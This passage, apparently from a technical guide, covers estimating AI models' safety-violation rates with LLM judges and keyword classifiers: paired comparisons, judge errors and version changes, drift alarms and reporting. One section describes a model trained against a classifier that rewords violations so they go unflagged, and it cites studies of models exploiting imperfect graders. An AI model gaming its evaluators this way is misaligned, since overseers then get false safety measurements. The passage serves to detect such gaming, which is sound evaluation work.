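Suppose the judge fails both models on 1% of prompts, only A on another 1%, and only B on a third 1%. Each model then has a failure rate of 2%. If both models answer the same 2,000 prompts, the difference between their rates has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.44 if each model answers a separate set of 2,000. Matching the precision of the shared set with separate sets would take almost twice as many judge calls. To add the classifier, the evaluator can use the earlier estimator, replacing each verdict with the difference between the two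 models' verdicts on a prompt, and each score with the difference between their scores. Any resampling has to keep the two answers to a prompt together.

Sharing prompts also cancels some of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly fails both models' answers to 1% of prompts, for instance by treating any mention of a drug dose as dangerous, both rates rise by a point and the difference stays the same. Missed violations don't cancel completely. Suppose the true rates are 4% and 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% on both models. It would report 4.56% and 2.78%, a difference of 1.78 points instead of 2. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J, here 0.89, so it has the right direction but is too small.

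The shrinkage can be much larger with a weak grader. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used language models in place of people in an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. The raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and calibrating them against human data removed the shortfall.

If a judge prefers one model's style, the resulting error does not cancel when the two models are compared. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 1% of model A's clean answers but 2% of model B's, because B writes in numbered steps that look like instructions. If both models have a true violation rate of 2%, the judge will create a false difference of almost one percentage point on any set of prompts. The evaluator therefore needs human labels for both models' outputs.

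*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured this kind of error between prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer looked for unsupported claims. The scorer seemed good overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false flags) of 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one follow-up prompt to 33.3% under another. These rates come from about 19 to 38 clean responses per prompt, and the differences were not statistically significant.

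A larger test on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. Measured with the scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. Measured with a second language model, used as the reference, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both measurements. Crayton concludes that researchers should use matched cases from both sides of a comparison to validate the difference they plan to report.

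### When the judge changes

A later measurement often needs a new judge because the provider has withdrawn the old one. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement ends researchers' access to models they need for comparative studies. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most generally available models, but sometimes only two weeks for preview models. It will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the two judges in Yagubyan's study, on January 14, 2027.

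A request to a retired Claude model returns an error, so the evaluator notices. Redirecting a name to another model is more dangerous because the request still succeeds, as with the redirect from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Google gives two weeks' notice before it moves a name ending in "latest", and says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

A new version may differ from the old one in more than strictness. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open judges score the same research proposals, and found three kinds of change:

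| Change | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Average score moves | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the scores |
| Order changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Scores stop distinguishing | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new judge |

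The last judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so reading a few of its replies might not have revealed the problem. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls before switching judges. They set their thresholds for telling the three cases apart after seeing some of the data, so the thresholds are provisional. They also found that a hand-picked test set can give a misleading estimate of the change. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 hand-picked proposals and by 0.73 on the larger collection.

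### A fixed set and a fresh sample

To separate a changed judge from a changed model, the evaluator needs both a fixed set of stored outputs and a new random sample:

1. Keep the outputs from the first judged sample, with their verdicts, sampling probabilities and any human labels.
2. Before the old judge disappears, run it on this set again. Differences from its stored verdicts show the normal run-to-run variation, or a change that the provider did not announce.
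3. Run the new judge on the same set and report how many verdicts changed in each direction.
4. At each later measurement, draw a fresh random sample of the model's current outputs and grade it with the new judge.

In the earlier sample of 2,000 outputs, the old judge failed 43. If the new judge fails 55 of the same outputs, 38 that the old judge also failed and 17 that it passed, its failure rate is higher by 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.1. The change of judge could then account for all of a rise in the evaluated model's measured failure rate from 2.1% to 2.7%.

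Comparing the old and new outputs under the new judge is safer than subtracting 0.6 points from every later result, because the two judges may differ more on new kinds of output. Human labels on the fixed set can show whether the new judge is more accurate or merely different. If the classifier changes, the evaluator should run the new one on the fixed set too.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used the fixed set as a continuous alarm. The judge repeatedly rescored a set of human-labelled items while scoring a product's new outputs. Changes in the product cannot affect those items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. After an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the alarm correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When a stricter judge prompt lowered the product's scores, the alarm correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120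 runs.

Frequent checks need a test designed for repeated use. Li found that an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method multiplies factors that average 1 as long as the judge stays the same. If the judge doesn't change, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it, so 20 can serve as the alarm threshold. An evaluator who measures once a quarter can use the simple comparison above.

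The fixed set provides no information about new traffic. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a judge agrees less with people because the evaluated conversations have changed, even if the judge has not. A classifier can also drift this way. For example, if users start asking more medical questions, it may produce more false flags while the violation rate stays the same. The fresh judged sample corrects for the classifier's drift, but detecting a drop in the judge's accuracy requires fresh human labels.

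### When a model learns to satisfy the classifier

The classifier's errors can change most when a developer trains the model to avoid its flags. Suppose the flags fall by 90%, from 4,540 to 454 in 100,000 outputs. The same fall could come from two very different outcomes:

| | Before training | Violations removed | Violations reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged violations | 1,600 | 160 | 160 |
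| Unflagged violations | 400 | 400 | 1,840 |
| False flags | 2,940 | 294 | 294 |
| Total flags | 4,540 | 454 | 454 |
| True violation rate | 2.00% | 0.56% | 2.00% |

The failure rates from before training give an estimate of 0.58% in both cases. This is almost right if the model has stopped breaking the rule, but far too low if the model has learned wording that the classifier misses. In a fresh random sample of 2,000 outputs, the judge would give failing verdicts to about 11 outputs in the first case and 40 in the second. Judging only flagged outputs would not distinguish the cases, because both contain 160 flagged violations.

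Pinterest's filters may be a mild example of this problem, because they removed content according to the same kind of score that then measured the result. Sampling error in the labels could explain part of the overstated effects, but probably not all of it.

If the developer also trains the model against the judge, the judged sample has the same weakness, and the evaluator needs human labels or a judge not used in training. Zhang and Yang tested a weak form of optimization against a judge by having proposals revised over six rounds in response to its feedback, and detected no moderate or large gain specific to that judge. Training is a much stronger form of optimization than six revisions, and they cite other studies in which models did exploit imperfect graders.

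### What to report

The evaluator's report should state:

- which outputs the rate describes, and whether it estimates the judge's standard or the human one
- the judge's exact version, the dates and settings, the number of verdicts per output and the number missing
- how often repeated verdicts disagreed
- the number of human labels, the rule for settling disputes, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals
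- the classifier's version, and whether it trained on any of the judged sample
- how the evaluator drew the sample, with the sampling probabilities and weights
- the estimate, its interval and the sources of chance that the interval covers

For a comparison, Fiedler adds the judge's error rates on each model and a statement of whether the models share a correction. For a repeated measurement, the report should also give the result on the fixed set. A paragraph for the worked example, with a fictional judge called J-5, could read:

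> By the judge's standard, an estimated 2.0% of the model's 100,000 stored outputs break the safety rule (95% interval 1.7% to 2.4%, covering the choice of outputs and the judge's random variation). The judge, J-5 (version of November 9, 2026), graded each sampled output once on December 1, at high effort and with default sampling. Version 3 of the keyword classifier, which was not trained on any of these outputs, flagged 4,540 of the 100,000. J-5 found violations in 183 of 520 randomly chosen flagged outputs and 6 of 1,480 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The estimate weights these two rates by each group's share of all outputs (4.54% and 95.46%). No verdicts were missing. In a repeat run on 1,000 random outputs, 5 verdicts changed. Two people labelled a separate random set, and a third settled disputes. J-5 flagged 45 of the 50 outputs they labelled as violations (sensitivity 90%, interval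 79% to 96%) and passed 990 of the 1,000 they labelled as clean (specificity 99%, interval 98.2% to 99.5%). Correcting for the judge's errors gives a rate of 1.1% by the human standard (interval 0.3% to 1.9%).

Some faults in the pipeline leave traces that an evaluator can look for before publishing:

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The classifier flags 130 outputs in a random sample of 2,000, when its overall rate predicts about 91, give or take 9 | The sample is not random, or two versions of the classifier are in use |
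| The classifier agrees with the judge almost perfectly on the judged sample but not on new outputs | The classifier trained on the judged sample |
| A judge with sampling on returns identical explanations every time | The software is returning saved replies instead of calling the judge |
| The response names a different model from the request | The provider has redirected the name or used a fallback model |
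| Missing verdicts rise, or are more common for one model | Refusals, token limits or changes in the reply format |
| The judge's rate on the fixed set moves by more than its usual variation | The judge, its prompt or its settings have changed |
| Flags fall sharply but the judge's rate on fresh random samples does not | The model has learned to avoid the classifier's flags |
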